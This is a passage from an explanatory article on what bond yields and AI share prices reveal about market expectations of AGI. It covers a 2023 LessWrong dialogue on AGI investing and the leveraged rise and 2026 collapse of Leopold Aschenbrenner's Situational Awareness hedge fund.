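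They tested whether this could be chance by shuffling the release dates within each year 5,000 times. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, the p-value was 0.039 after correcting for the number of bonds tested. A second method, which shifted the yields in time, gave a p-value of 0.08. With 30 days on either side, neither method gave a significant result, so the evidence for the pattern is only suggestive.

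Halperin told Roytburg that falling yields would suggest the market had on average been disappointed. But Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their date for AGI earlier or later, and yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that moved it earlier. That is hard to explain as disappointment, unless investors had expected even more progress.

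*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Lustig and Paron, offers another explanation, that AI growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. In Caleb Maresca's model, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI moves wealth to people who own shares, while those who rely on safe bonds expect to become poorer and save more. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.

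If Maresca is right, low rates don't show that markets doubt AGI, and someone who shorts bonds could lose money even when AGI arrives. The 2023 post anticipated part of this objection, arguing that rich investors move prices most, so their wish to spend more today would raise rates even if most people gained little. It also argued that 30% growth could not happen without benefits across the economy. The two sides disagree about who sets the price of safe bonds, and the release-date evidence can't settle that.

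### Why share prices are harder to read

Extinction would make shares worthless, so fear of AI can cancel out hope in their prices. Faster growth doesn't clearly raise them either. Suppose dividends grow with the economy forever, and leave risk aside. A share's price is then next year's dividend D divided by r − g, and substituting the formula for r gives

P = D/(ρ + (σ − 1)g)

With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, shares cost 100 times the dividend however fast the economy grows. If σ is 2 instead, raising growth from 2% to 5% cuts the price from 33 times the dividend to 17.

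An AI company's profits might grow much faster than the economy, as buyers of its shares hope. But those buyers still have to allow for interest rates, which Aschenbrenner did not do in his chapter. If real rates rose from 3% to 10%, a profit due in ten years would have to be almost twice as large to keep the share's value the same.

AI shares may also be expensive because investors fear that AI will take their income. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper written mostly by AI agents, models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against that loss. In the model, a 1% yearly chance of such an event roughly doubles the price of AI shares relative to their dividends, compared with other shares. Buyers accept lower average returns in exchange for protection, so high prices don't necessarily mean that investors are making a mistake.

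Single-day price reactions are no clearer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September 2026 that OpenAI's Astra model had reached AGI. On the next trading day, Nvidia fell 2% while CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose 15%. An analyst told Roytburg that traders sell Nvidia shares to buy stocks like CoreWeave.

### The portfolio LessWrong discussed in 2023

Some readers of these forums had already decided that markets were wrong and wanted to know what to buy. In the dialogue *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI* (November 2023), Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, put that question to three people with experience in finance.

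Noah Kreutter, an options trader, favored shares exposed to AI, bets on large price swings, and a short position in long-dated bonds. Bonds would fall if AGI raised interest rates, for the reasons Chow and colleagues gave. He also liked cheap property, because a fixed-rate mortgage lets the borrower keep paying today's rate after rates rise. The shares he named were TSMC, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Nvidia and ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment.

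Kreutter bet on price swings by buying call options, which give the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Suppose a share costs $100, and $12 buys the right to purchase it for $130 in three years. If the share reaches $200, the option pays $70, nearly six times its cost. If it reaches only $130, the buyer loses the $12 despite correctly predicting a 30% rise. Kreutter thought options were cheap because other traders underestimated how much prices would move. He also liked that an option buyer can't lose more than the price paid, whereas someone who borrows to buy shares may face a margin call (a lender's demand for more cash).

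Will Eden, a biotech investor, preferred broad index funds because he doubted that anyone could know which companies would keep AI's gains, and an index fund would own the winners regardless. Zvi Mowshowitz, a former trader, was happy to pick individual shares but wary of shorting bonds. He warned that rates might fall for years before they rose, and that an investor could run out of money before then.

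Habryka also brought up a more diversified list from Peter McCluskey's *Investing for a World Transformed by AI*. McCluskey owned shares in smaller semiconductor suppliers, solar manufacturers and companies that build power lines. The panel thought the list reasonable, though Kreutter would have added TSMC. Mowshowitz avoided TSMC because of the geopolitical risk.

Habryka settled on a milder plan than Kreutter's and left out the bond short. He would put about half his money in broad index funds, 20% in a technology or AI fund, 3–5% in each of Kreutter's six companies, and 2–5% in long-dated options.

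### How good was the advice?

In a backtest posted in the LessWrong comments about a year later, Kreutter's six shares, weighted by company size, had returned 60% a year, far more than the S&P 500. Returns for fund investors depended on which fund they chose. iShares' IRBO, an AI index fund mentioned in the dialogue, gained only 12% in 2024, while a general technology fund gained 34%. IRBO's largest holdings had included MicroStrategy, which a former hedge-fund employee in the comments described as basically a leveraged bet on cryptocurrency and interest rates.

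The same commenter objected to comparing the six shares directly with the S&P 500, because anyone can raise expected returns by taking more risk. A fairer test is the Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above what cash earns by volatility, a measure of how widely returns vary around their average. The six shares had a Sharpe ratio of 2.0, which the commenter called very good. If cash earned 5%, their 60% return implies volatility of about 27%. If an index fund was half as volatile and returned 20%, an investor who borrowed at 5% to double their holding would have made 35% at the same risk as the six shares. The 60% return should therefore be compared with 35% rather than 20%.

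Even a high Sharpe ratio over one year is weak evidence that AI shares were underpriced. The six companies rose and fell on much the same news, so they were closer to one successful bet than six. The test also left out the options and the bond short. One commenter estimated that the short would lose about 2% a year if the world stayed normal, but added that a paper put the figure at around 0.5%. Another pointed to evidence from 2013 that long-dated options far above the current share price lose money on average, because some buyers treat them like lottery tickets. If that still holds, Kreutter's options were overpriced even if he was right about AI.

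Volatility also reduces long-run growth directly. An investor who gains 30% and then loses 30% ends with $91 of every $100, while gains and losses of 15% leave about $98. The average return is zero in both cases. As an approximation,

compound growth ≈ average return − (volatility)²/2

With an average return of 6.1%, volatility of 15% leaves growth of 5% a year, and volatility of 30% leaves 1.6%.

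Leverage makes the problem worse, because doubling a position doubles its expected gain above cash but quadruples the loss from volatility. Suppose AI shares have volatility of 30%, and an investor expects them to beat cash by 15 points a year. The position that maximizes long-run growth is the expected gain above cash divided by volatility squared, 0.15/0.09, or about 1.7 times the investor's capital. If the shares beat cash by only 6 points, that position grows 2.5 points a year slower than cash, while an unleveraged one grows 1.5 points faster. The investor does worse than cash by overestimating the gain, despite being right that the shares would beat it. Some commenters on the dialogue nonetheless suggested funds that triple the daily moves of semiconductor or technology shares.

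### Will the money be worth anything?

Mowshowitz argued that people who expect AGI should choose investments that pay off in futures where money is still useful. Money would be useless if everyone died, and a new regime might not honor existing property. If AI made everything plentiful, people might hardly need money. One commenter thought it pointless to enter that era rich. Others replied that AI would still cost money to use, and that people who could no longer sell their labor would need savings even more.

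An AI share's value to its owner depends on how useful money will be to them after AGI. Suppose a share costs $100 and has an even chance of being worth $250 with AGI or $50 without it. Its average payoff is $150. If a dollar after AGI is only a fifth as useful to the owner as a dollar now, the share is worth $50 to them. If the owner loses their salary to AGI, and each dollar is therefore twice as useful, the share is worth $275 to them. So AI shares are a better investment for a programmer who fears losing work than for someone who expects abundance for all.

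Philanthropists disagree about the same question. If AGI arrives soon, donors concerned about its dangers may suddenly need a lot of money, and AI shares would provide it then. But this hedge works only if money can still make AI safer that late. Habryka suspected that it would be hard to turn the money into more AI safety research. The panel suggested lobbying, or paying top researchers not to build AGI, though Eden doubted that many would accept. Chow and colleagues' reasoning favors borrowing now, while interest rates are too low, and spending the money on AI safety immediately. AI shares are an especially poor hedge for a foundation whose donors made their fortunes in AI, because a crash would reduce both its investments and the donations it receives.

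### Does buying AI shares speed up the danger?

Many people on these forums think AGI could kill everyone, so Habryka asked whether it was right to profit from AGI. Buying a share from another investor gives the company no money, but it can help the company a little by raising the share price. Technology companies pay staff partly in shares, so a higher price makes hiring cheaper. Kreutter thought an ordinary investor's effect was too small to matter but that billionaires should consider theirs. Mowshowitz was against investing in private labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where new money could make a difference, but said Microsoft and Google already had all the money they could use.

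That defense has weakened since 2023. Google, Amazon and Meta now spend more cash than they bring in, and Halperin cites a Meta bond sale of about $27 billion as an example of how much they borrow. When a company depends on outside money, the price of its shares and bonds affects how much it can build. A large fund might therefore make a difference, though one small shareholder still makes almost none.

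Habryka worried more that owning the shares would distort people's judgment. Shareholders who campaign for strict AI regulation would lose money if they succeeded, and he had urged friends at AI companies to sell their stakes because he thought so much exposure made it hard to think clearly. He considered setting up a fund to buy safety researchers' shares, so that they could blow the whistle or call for a halt without ruining themselves financially. Such a fund would be hard to run because companies often forbid employees to hedge their shares. Mowshowitz wasn't concerned about his own judgment, since his holdings were a small hedge against much larger things he stood to lose.

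## What happened when Aschenbrenner's fund bet on this view?

Aschenbrenner built a business on AI shares, which Mowshowitz treated as a small hedge. In July 2024, a month after publishing his essay, he launched Situational Awareness, a hedge fund (a private fund that can borrow heavily and bet against shares as well as buy them). He had never managed money before. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) says he raised a reported $225 million from the investor Daniel Gross, the former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, and Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. The fund had $45 billion by early July 2026, but lost two-thirds of its value by the end of that month.

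### What the fund bought and bet against

Aschenbrenner mostly bought shares in companies that supply the AI labs, because he expected the things they sell to become scarce. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the data-center operators CoreWeave and Nebius, the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Sandisk, the fuel-cell company Bloom Energy, and bitcoin miners that had switched to AI. The miners already had sites with large power connections, which new data centers can wait years for. These choices follow from his essay, where he named power and chips as the main limits on AI's growth.

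He also shorted software companies, including Salesforce and Intuit according to The Free Press, because he expected AI to replace their products. Short positions normally protect a fund when the whole market falls. These gave less protection, because if other investors lost faith in AI, data-center shares would fall while software shares recovered, and the fund would lose on both positions.

About a third of the holdings were stakes in private companies by late July 2026, mainly a multibillion-dollar investment in Anthropic.

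Outsiders followed the fund through its 13F filings, the quarterly reports in which large US investment managers list their holdings. In March 2026, the largest holding on the list was Bloom Energy (Fortune 2026). A 13F covers US-listed shares on the last day of the quarter and comes out about six weeks later. It omits short positions and foreign investments (Fortune 2026), as well as most private stakes, and doesn't show how much a fund has borrowed. Fortune also reported that derivatives were omitted, but the fund's filing for September 2026 included call options. Someone who copied Aschenbrenner's list would have missed the bets against software, the Anthropic stake and the debt.

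### A gain of 439% and a loss of 67%

The fund gained 67%, 33% and 56% in the last three quarters of 2025 and another 439% in the first half of 2026, according to Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a blog post. On July 30 Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had lost 67% that month but was still up 80% for the year, as Sen and Saini (2026) reported for Reuters. Those figures are consistent. For each $100 at the start of the year,

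$100 × 5.39 × 0.33 = $178

Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* that by the end of September the fund was up 88.5% for the year but down 65% for the quarter. Those figures also fit a 439% gain in the first half, and imply that the fund grew by about 6% in August and September.

The result for each investor depended on when they joined. The table applies the reported returns to $100.

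| Joined at the start of | Value at the end of June 2026 | Value at the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $1,868 | $654 |
| July 2025 | $1,118 | $391 |
| October 2025 | $841 | $294 |
| January 2026 | $539 | $189 |
| July 2026 | $100 | $35 |

Someone who joined in July needs a gain of 186% to get their money back, and most of the fund's money came late. At the returns in the table, the original $225 million would have grown to about $4.2 billion by the end of June, less than a tenth of the fund. The rest was mostly newer money and the profits on it.

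A fund can therefore have high returns while its investors lose money. Suppose someone put in $1 million in April 2025 and, impressed by the results, another $10 million on July 1, 2026. By the end of September they would have had about $10 million of their $11 million left, although the fund had gained 554% since their first investment. On July 24, Aschenbrenner described the fall in his shares as a buying opportunity and suggested it was a good time to add money, according to AsiaOne's *Gen Z AI star Leopold Aschenbrenner's $57b hedge fund faces meltdown* (2026).

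Some reports say the fund had more than $20 billion at its peak, and others say $45 billion. The higher figure fits the other numbers better. A 67% loss on $45 billion is about $30 billion, which matches the estimate the fund gave its investors, according to Lutz (2026) in *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI*. A $20 billion fund would have lost only about $13 billion and had less than $7 billion left, but reports put the remainder at $10 billion or more. The lower figure is probably older, since a fund that gains 439% in six months doubles about every two and a half months, even without new money.

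### July 2026

The losses began when investors started to doubt that AI spending would pay off. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that memory-chip shares, including SK Hynix and Sandisk, fell 30%, and that semiconductor shares had their worst month since 2002. Software shares such as Adobe rose at the same time, so the fund lost money on both its bets on chips and its bets against software.

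BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 remained near its record. But a Morgan Stanley momentum index, which tracks recently strong shares against recently weak ones, fell 17.4% in four trading days, its worst four-day fall ever. Many funds held the same winning shares as Aschenbrenner and sold them at the same time.

His lenders then made margin calls. He sold shares to raise the cash, which pushed prices down further and led to more margin calls. Rival traders had worked out what he owned and shorted those shares because they expected he would have to sell. Aschenbrenner compared the process to a bank run.

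By Wednesday, July 29, Aschenbrenner was trying to sell private stakes, including $3.5 billion of Anthropic shares, to the investment firms Sequoia and Greenoaks. That deal failed. He negotiated past midnight with two much larger hedge funds, Citadel and Millennium, and before the market opened on Thursday, Citadel bought most of his public portfolio for over 10% less than its market value. He paid off his lenders and kept the Anthropic stake.

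The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that shares the fund had owned jumped the day news of the sale came out. Fear of more forced selling had probably pushed their prices down, so at least part of July's fall had little to do with AI's prospects.

### How borrowing turned a fall into a collapse

Son reports that the fund's leverage reached 400%. Roytburg describes it both as three to four times and as three to four borrowed dollars for every dollar of capital, but these are different amounts. A fund that has $100 and borrows $300 owns $400 of shares, or four times its capital, while one that borrows $400 owns five times its capital.

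At four times capital, a fall of about 17% is enough to lose 67%:

4 × 16.75% = 67%

A fund that both buys and shorts shares can suffer the same loss. With $100 of capital, it might own $250 of AI shares and be short $150 of software shares. If the AI shares fall 20% and the software shares rise 11%, the fund loses $66.50.

These examples don't show what Situational Awareness actually held. A fund that held four times its capital in shares that fell 30% would have lost 120% of its capital and gone bankrupt. Aschenbrenner must have held less than that in the worst-hit shares, or sold some of them as they fell. His private stakes may also have made the reported loss smaller, because they don't have a daily market price.

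Margin calls make the damage permanent. Suppose a fund with $100 of its own money holds $400 of shares, and its lender limits the shares to four times the fund's capital. Prices then fall 10% three times.

| | Shares before the fall | Shares after the fall | Fund's own capital | Shares it must sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10% fall | $400 | $360 | $60 | $120 |
| Second | $240 | $216 | $36 | $72 |
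| Third | $144 | $130 | $22 | $43 |

Prices are now down 27%, and the fund has lost 78% of its money. Without the forced sales, it would have been bankrupt, owing $300 against shares worth $292. But because it sold those shares, it can't fully recover when prices do. If the shares return to their starting price, the fund will have only about $54, or $30 if it has repaid all its debt, as Situational Awareness did. An investor who hadn't borrowed would be back to $100.

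A fund that sells in a hurry loses even more. If it owns shares worth four times its capital and sells them all at a 10% discount, it loses 40% of its capital.

### After the collapse

Jane Street, a trading firm that had invested in the fund, lost $15 billion in July, much of it on that investment, according to Globes' *ענקית מסחר חשאית הפסידה 15 מיליארד דולר בחודש אחד* (2026). Hedgeweek's *Fed and BoE tighten scrutiny of banks' trading-firm exposures* describes how the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England then looked more closely at how much banks had at stake with such firms.

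Aschenbrenner was investing again within about a week, starting with a $400 million bet. By September 30 his fund owned more than $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI computing, and much smaller stakes in four other companies, including the bitcoin miners CleanSpark and IREN. It also had call options on Nebius, Sandisk, Bloom Energy and a fund of memory-chip shares. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that SharonAI fell 58% in October, IREN 41% and Nebius 35%.

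The filing doesn't show whether Aschenbrenner still owned these shares when they fell. If he kept the whole SharonAI stake, he lost about $255 million on it in October, which is under 3% of a fund with more than $10 billion. The fall was far steeper than July's, but it did much less harm because it involved a single share and no borrowing.

Anthropic now matters more to the fund than any of these. The company went public in November at $83 a share. Its shares closed at $97.17 on the first day but traded as low as $73.85 on November 25, 11% below the offering price. Before the offering, the fund's stake was worth an estimated $5 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. After the offering, about 70% of the portfolio was in public companies, up from about 30% in August. Much of the increase came from the listing of Anthropic, previously the fund's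 largest private holding.

In a letter of more than 160 pages dated November 24, Aschenbrenner forecast "full-on superintelligence" in 2028. He expects the leading labs to end 2027 with a revenue run rate above $1 trillion and thinks their current valuations reflect only modest growth. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of about $105 billion in August, which would have to double roughly every five months for those two companies alone to reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

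Aschenbrenner has also changed his view of who will profit. In 2024 he hinted that Nvidia's share price was far too low. Butcher reports in *Morning Coffee* that Aschenbrenner now expects Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft and Apple to lose their competitive advantages, but says he would still make Anthropic his largest position if he were starting again. His wife is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, so he is not a detached judge of the company.

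JPMorgan withdrew its lending after the crisis. The fund has stopped borrowing and shorting for now, is not accepting new money, and is looking for a chief risk officer. Aschenbrenner described the new policy as "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." But he has talked to banks about borrowing again, including Jefferies, which had earlier turned the fund down because of concerns about its hedging. He told investors that any future leverage would be lower, and he may raise more money in 2027.

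### Was only the borrowing wrong?

Many accounts blame the collapse on leverage rather than on the thesis. Stanciuc writes that Aschenbrenner may well be right about AI infrastructure, but that poor risk management caused the fund to collapse. Jin, Rudegeair and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *His Wedding Guests Were Arriving* that he borrowed too much. Jerry Diao, who runs a Wall Street coaching firm, told Son that many people had seen the collapse as inevitable. The jump in share prices after the sale to Citadel supports blaming leverage, and so does Jefferies' earlier refusal to lend.

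The October fall is harder to explain this way. The fund had already sold its old portfolio and had no debt, yet several of the kinds of shares it had favored fell by a third or more. Forced selling by other investors may have contributed, but Hedgeweek attributes the fall to doubts about valuations and about how companies would pay for their data centers. An investor who had bought the same shares in September without borrowing would still have lost a lot. This is some evidence that the shares had been overpriced, although the new prices could have been too low.

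The leverage and the thesis were also harder to separate than these accounts imply. The Free Press accuses Aschenbrenner of going "full Kelly", which it describes as seeking the highest return with no regard for risk. But the Kelly criterion, the rule for maximizing long-run growth, does allow for risk. If AI shares have volatility of 30%, it recommends holding four times one's capital only if the shares can be expected to beat cash by 36 points a year:

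0.36/(0.30)² = 4

At 60% volatility, which is more realistic for shares that can lose 40% in a month, the required gain is 144 points. Only someone extremely confident about AI's near future could justify the fund's reported leverage this way. Varun quotes Aschenbrenner telling the *New Yorker* that his firm had arrogantly assumed it knew better than East Coast investors. If that confidence led him to borrow so much, his mistake was partly about AI shares and not just about risk management.

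### What the record can prove

Leverage magnifies gains as well as losses. A fund that always held shares worth four times its capital would gain 439% if those shares rose about 52%, because 1.524⁴ is about 5.39. Interest and the drag from volatility, which this calculation leaves out, would raise the required gain. Situational Awareness's average leverage is not public, so outsiders can't tell how much of its return came from choosing good shares. A fair comparison would be a broad fund of chip and data-center shares with the same leverage.

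The number of good quarters is also weak evidence of skill, because the fund's purchases of chip, power and data-center shares and its bets against software all depended on one prediction and did well or badly together. Critics told Son that Aschenbrenner was more lucky than smart, and the returns can't show whether they were right.

His written forecasts are better evidence of skill, because he published them before the fund existed. He expected spending on AI infrastructure to grow enormously, and it did. Investors who bought shares in the suppliers before others expected this growth made a lot of money. Their gains support the claim that some AI shares were underpriced in 2024, at least relative to their prices two years later.

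It is much weaker evidence about the prices of July 2026. By then Aschenbrenner's essay was famous, and his followers were studying each new filing for shares to buy. A share that was cheap when few people believed in the data-center boom can be expensive once everyone does, even if the boom continues.

The fund made its money on the part of Aschenbrenner's forecast that had already come true, the construction of data centers. Its gains don't show that AGI is close, because the shares it held could rise as companies ordered more chips and power, whether or not those orders led to AI that could do most human work. Lutz, citing the *New Yorker*, notes that the US economy is on course to grow about 3% in 2026, while Aschenbrenner has predicted growth above 10%.
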